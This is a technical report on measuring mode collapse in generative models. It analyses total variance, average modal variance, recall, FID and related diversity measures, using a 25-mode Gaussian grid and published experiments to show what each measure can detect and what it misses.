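# Measuring diversity loss in generative models: recall, total variance and average modal variance as detectors of mode collapse

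## What mode collapse is and what there is to measure

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a collection of examples, such as images of faces or handwritten digits, and produces new ones. Mode collapse is a failure in which the model's output stays convincing but loses part of the variety in the original collection. It became well known as a problem in generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) describes mode collapse as frequent in diffusion and flow-matching models, two later families that turn random noise into a picture step by step.

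Mode collapse is hard to measure because every output can look fine. Detecting it means noticing which kinds of output are missing, and that requires knowing what the model should have produced.

### Samplers, modes and a test case

Statisticians treat a dataset as draws from a probability distribution, which assigns a likelihood to every possible example. Nobody can write down that distribution for images. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) describes the problem as building a model that approximates the true distribution using only samples from it. A GAN, too, provides only samples, not the probability of any particular image. An evaluator therefore has to infer whether the two distributions match by comparing a set of real samples with a set of generated ones.

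A mode is a region where the data concentrate, such as one cluster of points or one kind of image. In MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, people usually count ten modes, one per digit, but a finer grouping could count sevens with and without a crossbar as two modes. The support of a distribution is the region in which it can produce samples.

For most real data the list of modes is a matter of opinion, so researchers test their measures on a mixture of Gaussians, where it is a matter of record. The experimenter picks some centres μ₁, …, μₘ, gives each a weight wᵢ (the weights add up to 1) and a spread Σᵢ, and defines the density

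p(x) = w₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + wₘ N(x; μₘ, Σₘ),

where N is the bell-shaped Gaussian density. Drawing a sample means picking a centre at random according to the weights and then adding Gaussian noise around it. In two dimensions, with the centres far apart, the samples form separate clouds on a sheet of paper, and the experimenter can point to the cloud that has gone missing. (Strictly, a Gaussian density never reaches zero, so the support of the mixture is the whole plane. In practice "support" means the region where samples turn up in noticeable numbers.)

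Mixtures also show one way a model can lose modes. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, fitted a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture, using three different criteria of closeness. Under two of them, one of which is related to the GAN objective, the best Gaussian covered one mode and left out other parts of the data. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the best Gaussian covered all the data but also put a lot of probability on the empty regions between modes. A model too simple for its data has to sacrifice either variety or realism, and the training objective determines which.

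### Three ways to lose the sevens

Suppose a tenth of the real digits are sevens, written in many styles, and someone samples 1,000 images from each of three faulty models.

- Mode dropping: the 1,000 images contain no sevens, because the model never makes one.
- Within-mode shrinkage: there are about 100 sevens, but they are all practically the same seven.
- Mode imbalance: there are about 10 sevens, and they vary as much as 10 real sevens would.

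Mode dropping removes the whole region of sevens from the support, and within-mode shrinkage reduces that region to a small patch. Mode imbalance leaves the support unchanged and affects only how often samples land in that region. A measure of whether the model could have produced a given real image therefore can't detect mode imbalance. That may be fine for an illustrator who can keep generating images until a seven appears, but it's a defect for someone who wants to train a digit reader on the samples.

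Mode dropping and mode imbalance are hard to tell apart in finite samples. A model that generates an average of one seven per 10,000 images has not dropped the mode, but about 90% of batches of 1,000 images will contain no sevens.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse*, used the same digits to explain the difference between losing modes and losing variety inside them. A GAN may never produce some digit classes, or it may produce all of them but in few writing styles. The difference matters because a remedy for one problem can leave the other in place. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, trained small GANs on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians. A plain GAN missed some of the Gaussians. Adding a gradient penalty, which is commonly used to stabilise training, helped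 the GAN cover more of them, but the samples within each one stayed tightly bunched.

Papers do not agree on what to call any of this, and the disagreement is bad enough to cause misreadings:

- *Early Quantization Shrinks Codebook* (2026) uses "mode collapse" for any reduction in the diversity and mode coverage of the output.
- *Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) treats "mode drop" and "collapse" as synonyms, both meaning that the model covers only parts of the support.
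- *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) applies "mode dropping" to modes that receive low density, which takes in severe mode imbalance.
- *CADMA* (2026), which introduces a newer diversity measure, reserves "mode dropping" for regions that the model still reaches with too few samples, and "mode collapse" for regions where it puts too many. Its mode-dropping score leaves out real samples with no generated neighbour at all. A model that made no sevens whatever could score zero on it, and the loss would show up in a separate coverage score.

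The term "mode collapse" is now also used for language models. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) defines "solution mode collapse" as a decline, during reinforcement learning, in the chance that two correct answers to a problem take different approaches. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) uses the similar term "model collapse" for a different problem, the degradation that builds up when each new model is trained on the output of the previous one.

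In the rest of this report, mode collapse means any loss of diversity in which modes vanish, shrink or receive too few samples. Mode dropping, within-mode shrinkage and mode imbalance mean the same as in the example of the sevens.

### Why looking at the samples is not enough

The obvious way to check for mode collapse is to look at the model's output. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) reports that practitioners can typically inspect tens to hundreds of images with existing tools. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the missing mode. If a mode holds a share p of the data, a perfect model will show none of it in n samples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For sevens in a set of digits, with p = 0.1 and n = 100, that probability is about 0.00003, so the absence of sevens is strong evidence that the model has dropped them. ImageNet, the photograph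 collection behind much of this research, has 1,000 classes. With p = 0.001, the probability rises to about 0.90, so the absence of a class from 100 images is almost no evidence that the model has dropped it. A viewer would need about 3,000 images from a perfect model for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of the class. Shrinkage within a mode is even harder to see, because the viewer has to know how much the real members of that class differ from one another.

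Theis and colleagues argued in 2015 that a person can look at so few of all possible images that they would not notice if a model produced only a small fraction of the plausible ones. A lookup table that returns stored training images would also go undetected. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, also listed the failure to detect dropped modes as a weakness of human inspection, since a model can do well by sticking to a few common modes.

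### Why one score is not enough

The usual substitute for looking is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. It passes real and generated images through Inception, a network pretrained to recognise objects, and summarises each set of resulting feature vectors by its mean m and covariance matrix C, as if the set were Gaussian. The score is the squared Fréchet distance between the two Gaussians,

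FID = ‖m_real − m_gen‖² + Tr(C_real + C_gen − 2(C_real C_gen)^½),

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better.

In one dimension, if the two means agree, FID reduces to (σ_real − σ_gen)², where σ is the standard deviation. With σ_real = 1, a model with σ_gen = 0.5 scores 0.25, and so does a model with σ_gen = 1.5. The first model has lost half the spread of the data, while the second scatters samples where the data are thin. Chen (2026) gives the general reason in *What FID Hides*: swapping the real and generated sets leaves FID unchanged, so it can't show the direction of an error.

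This happens with trained models too. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compared two GANs trained on MNIST, with FIDs of 32 and 29. One made realistic digits but only some of the ten, while the other made poor digits that seemed to cover all ten. A separate test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, added and removed whole classes and found that FID reacted to both changes without distinguishing them. FID therefore often registers dropped modes, but a reader cannot tell from the score alone that modes were dropped.

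A good absolute FID is not reassuring either. Chen adjusted 512 images of noise until their features had the mean and covariance of ImageNet's. The images still looked like noise, but they scored 24.7, while 512 real photographs scored 58.6 (small sets push FID up). According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), ImageNet's own validation images score 1.68 against the training images, while many recent generators report about 1.5 or less. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) found that 10,000 real training images, under 1% of ImageNet, score 4.13, and concluded that a model can have a low FID while covering the data poorly. Their experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random 10,000 images include about ten from each class, so nearly every class is still represented. It shows that a sparse sample of all the modes is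 enough for a low FID, but not that a model can miss modes without raising its FID.

Researchers report separate scores for realism and diversity because either score alone can favor a bad model. *Diagnosing Diversity Collapse and Validating Mask-Conditioned Diffusion for Labeled Microtubule Microscopy* (2026) followed an image model through training and found that realism kept rising late in training while diversity fell, so a score for realism alone would have picked the collapsed model. A score for diversity alone would be highest for incoherent samples that have nothing to do with the data.

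### The setting of the comparison, and what a detector should do

The most important comparison of measures for this report is in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), a study of what happens when generative models learn from other models' output. In a fully synthetic loop, the first model trains on real data, and every later model trains from scratch only on samples from earlier ones. The loop is useful for testing measures because it loses modes gradually, so they can be followed over a long decline. Alemohammad and colleagues ran it on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians with 25 modes, where the losses are visible in a plot.

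They also varied the sampling bias, which means sampling closer to the modes than the model's own distribution would. This gives better-looking but less varied output. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls the bias. For a Gaussian model with mean μ and covariance Σ, biased sampling draws from N(μ, λΣ). Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, λ = 0.25 halves the standard deviation, and λ = 0 returns only the mean. Practitioners routinely use equivalent controls in image generators. An evaluator therefore needs to know the setting, because low variety may come from the sampling rather than from what the model learned. The 25-mode comparison used λ = 1, so sampling bias did not affect its results.

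Alemohammad and colleagues followed three measures through the loop:

- Total variance is the mean squared distance of the generated samples from their overall mean.
- Average modal variance is the variance of each mode's samples about that mode's own centre, averaged over the modes.
- Recall is the fraction of real samples that fall inside the estimated support of the generated data. Its partner, precision, is the fraction of generated samples that fall inside the estimated support of the real data.

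A good detector's value should fall when modes vanish. A measure of overall spread may not fall, because spread depends on where the lost modes were.

The measure should also fall steadily as diversity is lost. If it stays near its maximum until most of the modes have gone, it gives no warning, and if it jumps about, it cannot rank two models. *CADMA* tests this on a mixture with seven modes by gradually moving generated samples from six of the modes into the seventh, and treats a straight line from 1 down to 1/7 as the correct result. That target is debatable because the six modes thin out together and stay present until late. The experiment therefore mostly produces mode imbalance, and someone who cares only about support would want the measure to stay high for longer. Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025), in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*, set a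 different requirement, that a recall measure should reward samples that cover the high-probability regions of the real data and also capture the full variation within each mode. What counts as a steady fall therefore depends on which kind of loss matters.

Finally, a detector should require only information that is available in practice. Total variance requires the least, since it can be computed from the generated samples alone, though real data is needed to know what value to expect. Average modal variance requires a list of the modes and a way to assign each sample to one, which are available for a mixture of Gaussians but not for a collection of photographs. Recall doesn't require a list of modes, but it needs real samples and a reliable way to measure the distance between two images.

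## Computing total variance, and why it can miss lost modes

The total variance of a set of samples is their mean squared distance from their overall mean. Each sample x is a vector of d numbers: two for a point in the plane, one per pixel or feature for an image. For n samples,

m = (1/n) Σ xᵢ and V = (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − m‖².

V equals the trace of the covariance matrix, because each diagonal entry of that matrix is the variance of one coordinate, and a squared distance is a sum over coordinates. Alemohammad and colleagues computed it as this trace. (Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes a slight downward bias, which hardly matters with thousands of samples.)

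V takes little computation because it is the trace of the features' covariance matrix, which needs only the diagonal entries. The Inception features behind FID have 2,048 coordinates, so V needs 2,048 entries, while the full matrix has about two million distinct ones. *FLD+* (2024), which proposes a replacement for FID, warns that estimating such a large matrix from limited samples makes FID scores inconsistent.

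The value of V depends on the units, since doubling every pixel value quadruples it. An evaluator therefore has to compare it with the total variance of real samples in the same coordinates. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, says that standard deviations should be compared only when the two distributions have a similar shape. The same condition applies to variances. When a model has lost modes, the distribution of its samples will often differ in shape from that of the real data.

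### Variance within modes and between them

Suppose mode i has weight wᵢ, centre μᵢ and internal variance vᵢ, which is the mean squared distance of its samples from μᵢ. Let dᵢ be the distance from μᵢ to the overall mean m. For a sample x from mode i,

x − m = (x − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − m),

and squaring both sides gives

‖x − m‖² = ‖x − μᵢ‖² + 2(x − μᵢ)·(μᵢ − m) + ‖μᵢ − m‖².

Now average over the samples of mode i. The product in the middle averages to zero, because the samples of a mode are centred on μᵢ, which leaves vᵢ + dᵢ². Averaging over the modes gives

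V = W + B, with W = Σ wᵢvᵢ and B = Σ wᵢdᵢ².

By the law of total variance, total variance is the sum of W, the average variance within modes, and B, the variance between modes. Estimating W requires assigning every sample to a mode. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (2026) uses this law to show that replacing a range of possible answers with their average can never increase the overall spread, and that the narrowing does not go away with more data. A generator that puts all of a mode's samples at that mode's centre likewise keeps B and loses W.

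So shrinkage within modes lowers V noticeably only if W is a sizeable part of the total. When modes are lost, the change in V depends mostly on where they were.

### A grid of 25 modes

In a hypothetical example, 25 equally weighted Gaussian modes lie on a 5 by 5 grid with coordinates −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and each has a standard deviation of 0.1 along each axis. Every mode has internal variance 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so the average within-mode variance W is 0.02. The mean squared coordinate along each axis is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2, so the between-mode variance B is 2 + 2 = 4 and the total variance V = W + B is 4.02.

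Now suppose a model produces only the modes at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). It has dropped 21 of the 25. The four that remain all lie at distance 2 from the mean, so B is still 4 and V is still 4.02. Other losses move V in either direction:

| Modes the model still produces | Modes lost | B | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.02 |
| All except the centre | 1 | 4.17 | 4.19 |
| The outer ring of sixteen | 9 | 5.50 | 5.52 |
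| The inner nine | 16 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2) | 21 | 4.00 | 4.02 |
| Two opposite corners | 23 | 8.00 | 8.02 |
| The centre only | 24 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The model with two modes has twice the total variance of the model with all 25. Each axis of the grid is in effect a five-point scale like those used in opinion surveys, and *A Mixed-Behavior Vote Model for Multimedia Subjective Quality Votes, Means, and Variances* (2026) notes that variance on such a scale is greatest when people vote only 1 or 5.

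Within-mode shrinkage barely changes V on this grid. If all 25 modes survived but every sample sat exactly on a centre, V would fall from 4.02 to 4.00, or by 0.5%. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of V is about 0.08, so this drop would be too small to detect.

Something similar may happen with real images. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a fully synthetic loop of diffusion models on CIFAR-10 in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*. The generated images gathered into many small clusters, while the region they covered as a whole stayed about the same. Later models increasingly copied their training images, and Shi and colleagues looked for a property of the training set that would predict this. An entropy estimate based on each image's distance to its nearest neighbour had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of their novelty score. The trace of the covariance, V, had a much weaker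 relationship with novelty. Part of that difference may arise because the novelty score also uses nearest-neighbour distances, and neither quantity measures the number of modes. Still, the result is decent evidence that images can clump together without much change in V.

### When losing a mode raises the total

The grid results follow from a simple rule. Suppose mode j disappears and the model shares out its weight among the others in proportion, so that every remaining weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − wⱼ). Measured from the old mean, the average squared distance of the remaining centres is (B − wⱼdⱼ²)/(1 − wⱼ). But the mean has also moved away from the lost mode, by a distance of wⱼdⱼ/(1 − wⱼ), and measuring from the new mean lowers the average by the square of that shift. The new between-mode variance is therefore

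B′ = (B − wⱼdⱼ²)/(1 − wⱼ) − wⱼ²dⱼ²/(1 − wⱼ)² = B/(1 − wⱼ) − wⱼdⱼ²/(1 − wⱼ)².

If all modes have the same internal variance, W does not change, and V rises exactly when B′ > B. Subtracting B from both sides and multiplying by (1 − wⱼ)²/wⱼ turns this into

dⱼ² < (1 − wⱼ)B.

On the grid, wⱼ = 0.04 and B = 4, so the threshold is 3.84. Removing the central mode, which has dⱼ = 0, raises B to 4/0.96, or about 4.17. The inner nine modes have squared distances of 0, 1 or 2, so losing any one of them raises V. The outer sixteen have squared distances of 4, 5 or 8, so losing any one of them lowers V, although losing (2, 0) lowers B only from 4 to 3.99.

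When internal variances differ, the same algebra shows that losing mode j raises V if vⱼ + dⱼ²/(1 − wⱼ) < V. A tight mode near the middle of the data is therefore the easiest to lose without lowering V. This means a model can score higher on V by dropping typical examples and keeping extreme ones. For a rare mode, V changes by roughly wⱼ(V − vⱼ − dⱼ²), so if one class in a thousand is lost, sampling error will usually hide the change, whether V rises or falls.

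Ecologists met this problem well before GANs existed. V is half the average squared distance between two samples drawn at random, and Rao's quadratic entropy, a standard index of biodiversity, is the average difference between two organisms drawn at random. The abstract of *Rao's quadratic entropy as a measure of functional diversity* reports as an "unexpected property" that the index may fall when the number of species rises. Pavoine and Bonsall (2009), in *Biological diversity*, proved that several different communities can reach the index's maximum, including communities with fewer species, and that two of them may have no species in common. Similarly, each of the grid's two pairs of opposite corners gives B = 8, the largest value possible on the grid, though the pairs share no corners.

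If all modes are equally common and equally far from one another, every dⱼ² equals B, so losing any mode lowers V. High-dimensional features have more room for such an arrangement than the plane does, but the fall in V is small. For m tight modes at a distance s from one another, V is about (s²/2)(1 − 1/m). Dropping one of ten modes lowers it by 1.2%, and dropping 500 of 1,000 lowers it by 0.1%. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) used toy sets of coloured shapes to show that average dissimilarity in general responds less to an additional mode when there are already many.

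### Noise, strays and direction

V also rises for reasons unrelated to modes. Adding independent noise with standard deviation s to each of d coordinates raises V by ds². A greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 coordinates, so faint grain can offset the drop in V caused by a real loss of variety.

A few stray samples have the same effect, because squaring gives distant points a lot of influence. Suppose a model has collapsed onto the central mode of the grid but scatters 1% of its samples evenly around a circle of radius 20. Its total variance is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 400, which is again 4.02. The strays would barely lower a realism score, since 99% of the samples look right. Comparing the median distance from the mean with that of the real data would expose this failure, but not the four-mode one, where every sample is at a plausible distance.

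The trace also ignores direction. A round cloud with variance 1 along each of two axes has the same total variance as a line with variance 2 along one axis and none along the other. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) compares images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with photographs from the COCO dataset. Along a direction in Inception's features that the paper associates with brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor scenes, the generated images had 0.56 times the variance of the photographs. Along a direction associated with food, they had 1.16 times the variance. When variances are summed, the excess along the food direction partly hides the loss along the other. The labels are approximate, since the named concepts reproduced both directions only loosely, but the variance ratios don't depend on them. Lee and Kim also found that the largest single contribution to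 FID, 24%, came mainly from a shift in the average towards simpler compositions with one subject, and such a shift doesn't change V.

### Counting the large eigenvalues

V ignores direction, but the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix show how the variance is spread across directions. They are the variances along a set of perpendicular axes, starting with the axis along which the samples vary most, and they add up to V. If V is normal but nearly all of it lies along one or two axes, the samples have lost diversity.

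In *Segmentation and Generation of Magnetic Resonance Images by Deep Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at the University of Queensland, Delplace (2019) trained three GAN designs on 11,328 slices of brain scans from 354 patients. Total variance does not reveal whether parts of the variation are missing, so Delplace also counted the eigenvalues larger than 1% of V.

The training images had a total variance of 409 and a count of 15. One GAN had a total variance of 340, the highest of the models trained for the standard 20 epochs (passes through the data), so an evaluator relying on V would have picked it as the most diverse. But its count was 2, and it failed Delplace's visual check. Another GAN had a lower total variance, 315, but a count of 12, and its images passed. The count clearly showed a loss that total variance missed, though this is one run per model on one dataset, and Delplace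 warned that two runs of the same model can end very differently.

When the grid example collapses to two opposite corners, the count falls from 2 to 1, because the eigenvalues are 8.01 along the diagonal and 0.01 across it, and 0.01 is far below 1% of 8.02. The count still misses the collapse to the four modes that left V at 4.02. The full grid and the four-mode model both have a variance of 2.01 along each axis and no correlation between the axes, so their covariance matrices are identical, and neither the count nor any other function of the covariance can distinguish them.

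FID fails here for the same reason. The two distributions also have the same mean, so the Fréchet distance between them, computed on the raw coordinates, is exactly zero. *FLD+* illustrates this with a single round Gaussian and a mixture of four Gaussians that has the same overall mean and covariance.

The 1% threshold is relative to the model's own total variance, so the count describes the shape of the cloud and not its size. A model stuck on one round mode of the grid still has a count of 2, the same as the full grid. One of Delplace's failed models had a total variance of 0 after rounding and a count of 6. The threshold also caps the count at 99. If a model produces 1,000 equally common, tight modes, all equally far apart, each of the 999 axes between them carries about 0.1% of the variance, and the count is 0. If it loses 950 of those modes, each of the 49 remaining axes carries about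 2%, and the count rises to 49. Real data are never this symmetrical, but the example shows that a rising count does not prove rising diversity. Delplace also acknowledged that the count does not indicate whether the model's main variations are the same as those in the real data.

A better repair is Friedman and Dieng's Vendi Score, which uses the eigenvalues of a different matrix. This n × n matrix contains the similarity of every pair of samples, with identical samples scoring 1. If λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix divided by n, the Vendi Score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), which can be read as an effective number of distinct samples. If similarity is close to 1 within a mode and close to 0 between modes, the score is about 25 for the full grid and about 4 for the four-mode model.

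The result of that calculation depends mostly on the choice of similarity function. Friedman and Dieng note that if similarity is the inner product of two feature vectors, the eigenvalues can be computed from a d × d matrix of the features, which is much faster. But for points in the plane that matrix has only two eigenvalues, so the score can't exceed 2 however many modes there are. To count the modes, the evaluator needs a similarity function that falls off at about the distance between neighbouring modes, and so needs a rough idea of that distance. The score also uses no real data, so Friedman and Dieng recommend reading it alongside a measure of quality.

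### Where total variance is still useful

If the data form one roughly Gaussian cluster, there are no other modes to lose, so B is zero and V is the variance within the cluster. A fall in V then means that the samples have become more alike. Alemohammad and colleagues proved that, in this setting, variance shrinks to zero when a Gaussian model is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. Sampling bias is also easy to account for, since it multiplies V by exactly λ. The individual eigenvalues are still worth printing, because V can stay the same if the cluster flattens in one direction and stretches in another.

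When the data has many modes, a very low V can signal near-total collapse, because it means that nearly all samples lie close to their mean. The share of samples farther than r from the mean is at most V/r². If V is 0.02 on the grid, at most 2% of the samples lie more than one unit from the mean, while 20 of the 25 mode centres in the real data lie farther out than that. A normal V does not rule out lost modes, as the four-mode model shows.

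Total variance is a crude check, but it is worth computing during training because it takes almost no extra compute. Delplace's best model of one design had a total variance of 329 after 20 epochs. A longer run of 60 epochs ended with a total variance of 0, and a check after every epoch would have shown when the collapse happened. Total variance is less useful when models are retrained on their own output. Shi and colleagues note that it usually takes an extremely large number of rounds for the variance to become negligible, while the quality and diversity of the images deteriorate quickly.

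## Computing the variance within each mode

Average modal variance leaves out the distances between modes, which made up nearly all of the total variance on the grid. The evaluator lists the modes, assigns each generated sample to one, computes the variance of each group about its own centre, and averages the results. If nᵢ samples land in mode i and their mean is mᵢ, then

vᵢ = (1/(nᵢ − 1)) Σ ‖x − mᵢ‖² and A = (1/M) Σ vᵢ,

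where the first sum runs over the samples in mode i and the second over the M modes. Each vᵢ is the trace of that group's covariance matrix. On the full grid, A is 0.02.

A is highly sensitive to shrinkage within modes. If every mode's standard deviation shrinks by 10%, A falls by 19%, while V falls by 0.1%. With 1,000 samples, or about 40 per mode, the standard error of A is about 3%, so the 19% fall would be easy to detect.

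### Assigning samples to modes

In a mixture of Gaussians, the simplest rule is to assign each sample to the nearest centre, but this also assigns samples that belong to no mode. For a 25-mode mixture, *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model* (2020) therefore generates 10,000 samples and counts a sample as "high quality" only if it lies within four standard deviations of its assigned centre. Only 70% of a plain GAN's samples met this criterion.

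Strays on that scale would greatly inflate the average. Suppose 30% of the samples on the grid sat halfway between neighbouring modes, 0.5 from the nearest centre. A would then be about 0.09 instead of 0.02, and it would stay above 0.07 even if all the other samples had collapsed onto the centres. Discarding samples more than four standard deviations from the nearest centre solves this and removes almost no legitimate samples, because a round two-dimensional Gaussian puts only about 0.03% of its samples that far out. The evaluator should report the discarded share, because it measures realism.

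For other data, class labels, a classifier or a clustering algorithm can assign samples to modes. If a model generates samples by requested class, the request can serve as the label, but a sample will go in the wrong group if the model draws a one when asked for a seven. A classifier avoids that error but can misclassify some samples. With clustering, the evaluator should fit the clusters to the real data and then keep them fixed. Clustering the four-mode model's output afresh into 25 groups would split the surviving modes, so there would be no empty groups to show that modes were missing.

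### What to enter for an empty mode

"The average variance of each mode" is an incomplete definition, because a mode without samples has no variance. When only four of the grid's 25 modes remain, all intact, the evaluator can skip the empty modes and average over the rest. This gives 0.02, the same value as for the full grid, so the metric doesn't detect the collapse. If the evaluator instead enters zero for each empty mode, the average is 4 × 0.02/25 = 0.0032, a fall of 84% that clearly indicates the collapse.

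Entering zero for each empty mode makes A fall in proportion to the number of lost modes, as long as the remaining modes keep their width. But the same value of A can then result from lost modes or narrowed ones. A model that keeps 4 of 25 modes at a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.0032, and so does a model that keeps all 25 but shrinks their standard deviation to 0.04. It is better to average over only the occupied modes and report their number next to the average. The first model then scores 0.02 with 4 modes occupied, and the second scores 0.0032 with all 25 occupied.

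A similar choice arises in the language-model study *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. Its diversity score compares pairs of correct answers to a problem, so it requires at least two. When a model has fewer, the study treats the score as missing rather than zero. This is sensible because failing a problem is not evidence about how varied a model's correct answers are. The drawback, which the study acknowledges, is that two models' averages may cover different sets of problems. Skipping empty modes has the same drawback.

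### Rare modes and unequal weights

A gives every mode the same weight. Weighting each mode by its share of the generated samples instead gives W, the within-mode part of total variance. An empty mode then has zero weight, so W stays at 0.02 for the four-mode model whether empty modes are skipped or entered as zero. If the weights come from the real data and empty modes are entered as zero, the average again falls when modes are missing.

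Weighting by share also hides shrinkage in rare modes. Suppose there are ten modes of equal width and one of them, with 1% of the samples, collapses to a point. W falls by 1% and A by 10%. Equal weights are therefore better for detecting shrinkage in rare modes, but they give the least reliable estimates as much influence as the most reliable ones.

Those estimates can be very unreliable when a mode has few samples. For a round Gaussian mode in two dimensions, the standard error of vᵢ is about 16% of its value with 40 samples and 100% with two. With one sample, the formula gives 0/0. Dividing by nᵢ instead of nᵢ − 1 avoids the undefined value but is worse overall, because a single sample then always has zero variance and two samples give half the true variance on average. A model with severe mode imbalance would then appear to have within-mode shrinkage too. The evaluator should generate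 more samples until each mode has a reasonable number, or set a minimum and report how many modes fell below it.

### Counting modes on Stacked MNIST

Many GAN papers count the modes without computing the variance within them. The usual test is Stacked MNIST, which places three random MNIST digits in the red, green and blue channels of one image. Each of the 1,000 possible triplets is a mode. In *Prescribed Generative Adversarial Networks*, Dieng, Ruiz and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on the real images and applied it to 10,000 generated ones. They counted a mode as captured if the classifier assigned at least one image to it. They also reported the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the generated and real distributions of labels, which is zero when the two match.

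| Model | Modes captured | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, a standard design | 392.0 | 8.012 |
| VEEGAN | 761.8 | 2.173 |
| PacGAN | 992.0 | 0.277 |
| PresGAN, the paper's own | 999.6 | 0.115 |

These figures are averages over five runs. The divergence is needed because the number of modes captured doesn't show how evenly the samples are spread across them. On ordinary MNIST, all four models captured all ten digits, but the divergence was 0.902 for DCGAN and 0.003 for PresGAN.

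Requiring only one image per triplet is a lenient test. A perfect model would produce about ten images of each triplet, so it would almost always score 1,000. If a model made one triplet at a tenth of the proper rate, that triplet would still be counted 63% of the time. Classifier errors can also inflate the count. If 1% of the images are misclassified, those 100 errors could add as many as 100 modes that the model never produces.

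The mode count and A each miss a failure that the other detects. A model that places all its samples exactly on the grid's 25 centres, in equal numbers, has a perfect count and a KL divergence of zero, but its A is zero. The model with four intact modes has a count of 4, but its A is perfect if the evaluator skips empty modes. Within-mode shrinkage also affects diffusion models. *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* analyses a simple diffusion model that loses variance within the modes of MNIST, and attributes the loss to an architecture that does not suit the data.

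### Two models with all 1,000 modes

Friedman and Dieng compared two GANs that both captured all 1,000 modes of Stacked MNIST. Their Vendi Score, the effective number of distinct samples, was 866.6 for PresGAN and 746.7 for Self-conditioned GAN, compared with 943.7 for the original data. To check whether imbalance between modes explained the gap, they also computed the effective number of modes from the label frequencies alone, which was 948.7 for PresGAN and 921.0 for Self-conditioned GAN, much closer to the original data's 950.8. They concluded that imbalance could not be the whole explanation.

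That conclusion is right, but it would be a mistake to read the remaining gap as a loss of handwriting styles. Friedman and Dieng defined the similarity of two images from the classifier's probabilities for them:

k(x, x′) = Σ_y √(p(y|x) p(y|x′)),

where y runs over the 1,000 classes. If the classifier is certain that two images show the same triplet, their similarity is 1, however differently someone might have written the digits. If it were certain about every image, the Vendi Score would equal the effective number of modes exactly. The Vendi Score can be lower only when some images split the classifier's probability between classes. The extra gap for Self-conditioned GAN therefore comes from ambiguous images, and a model that drew every triplet in a single clean style could still score close to 1,000.

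Measuring variety within a class requires a similarity function whose value varies within that class. Friedman and Dieng used a distance-based similarity on one-dimensional mixtures of Gaussians, and the Vendi Score rose from five to seven as they widened the modes.

### Measuring shrinkage without a list of modes

Wu and colleagues point out that measures based on class labels can only detect missing classes, and that they don't work at all for subjects such as faces, where nobody can list the classes. Their alternative looks for places where a generator's output is unusually dense. It takes a generated face as an anchor, compares it with many other generated faces using features from a face-recognition network, and averages a similarity s that is zero beyond a set distance. The collapse score for that anchor is

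1/(1 − log s̄),

where s̄ is the average similarity. The score is 0 if no other face resembles the anchor and 1 if all of them are identical to it. The mean and standard deviation over many anchors describe the generator as a whole. Wu and colleagues found that collapse of this kind was still common in the leading GANs of the time.

The method needs neither training data nor access to the model's parameters, so it suits a commercial model that users can only sample. But without real data, it can't distinguish a dense region that the model created from one that already existed in an unbalanced training set. The logarithm also compresses large differences, so a tenfold rise in s̄ from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the score only from 0.13 to 0.18.

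Fox and colleagues compare the generated data with real data, and give mode dropping and within-mode shrinkage separate scores. Let f_real and f_gen be the two densities. The entropy H of a distribution is the average of log(1/f(x)) over its own samples, and it is low when the samples are concentrated. The two scores are

- Recall Cross-Entropy (RCE), the average of log(f_real(x)/f_gen(x)) over real samples. It is high when the model puts little probability where real data are common, as with a dropped mode.
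- Recall Entropy (RE), which is H(gen) − H(real). It is negative when generated samples are more concentrated than real ones.

Fox and colleagues estimate the densities from the distance between each sample and its k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 5. For sets of equal size in d dimensions, RE becomes d times the difference between the average log distance within the generated set and that within the real set. This calculation therefore doesn't require a list of modes.

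They tested RE on an ImageNet diffusion model by increasing its guidance, which makes images more typical of their class and less varied. RE fell clearly, while RCE, coverage (the fraction of real samples with a generated sample close by) and one other diversity measure barely changed. This is good evidence that RE detects shrinkage that coverage misses, but the experiment did not include the 2019 version of recall.

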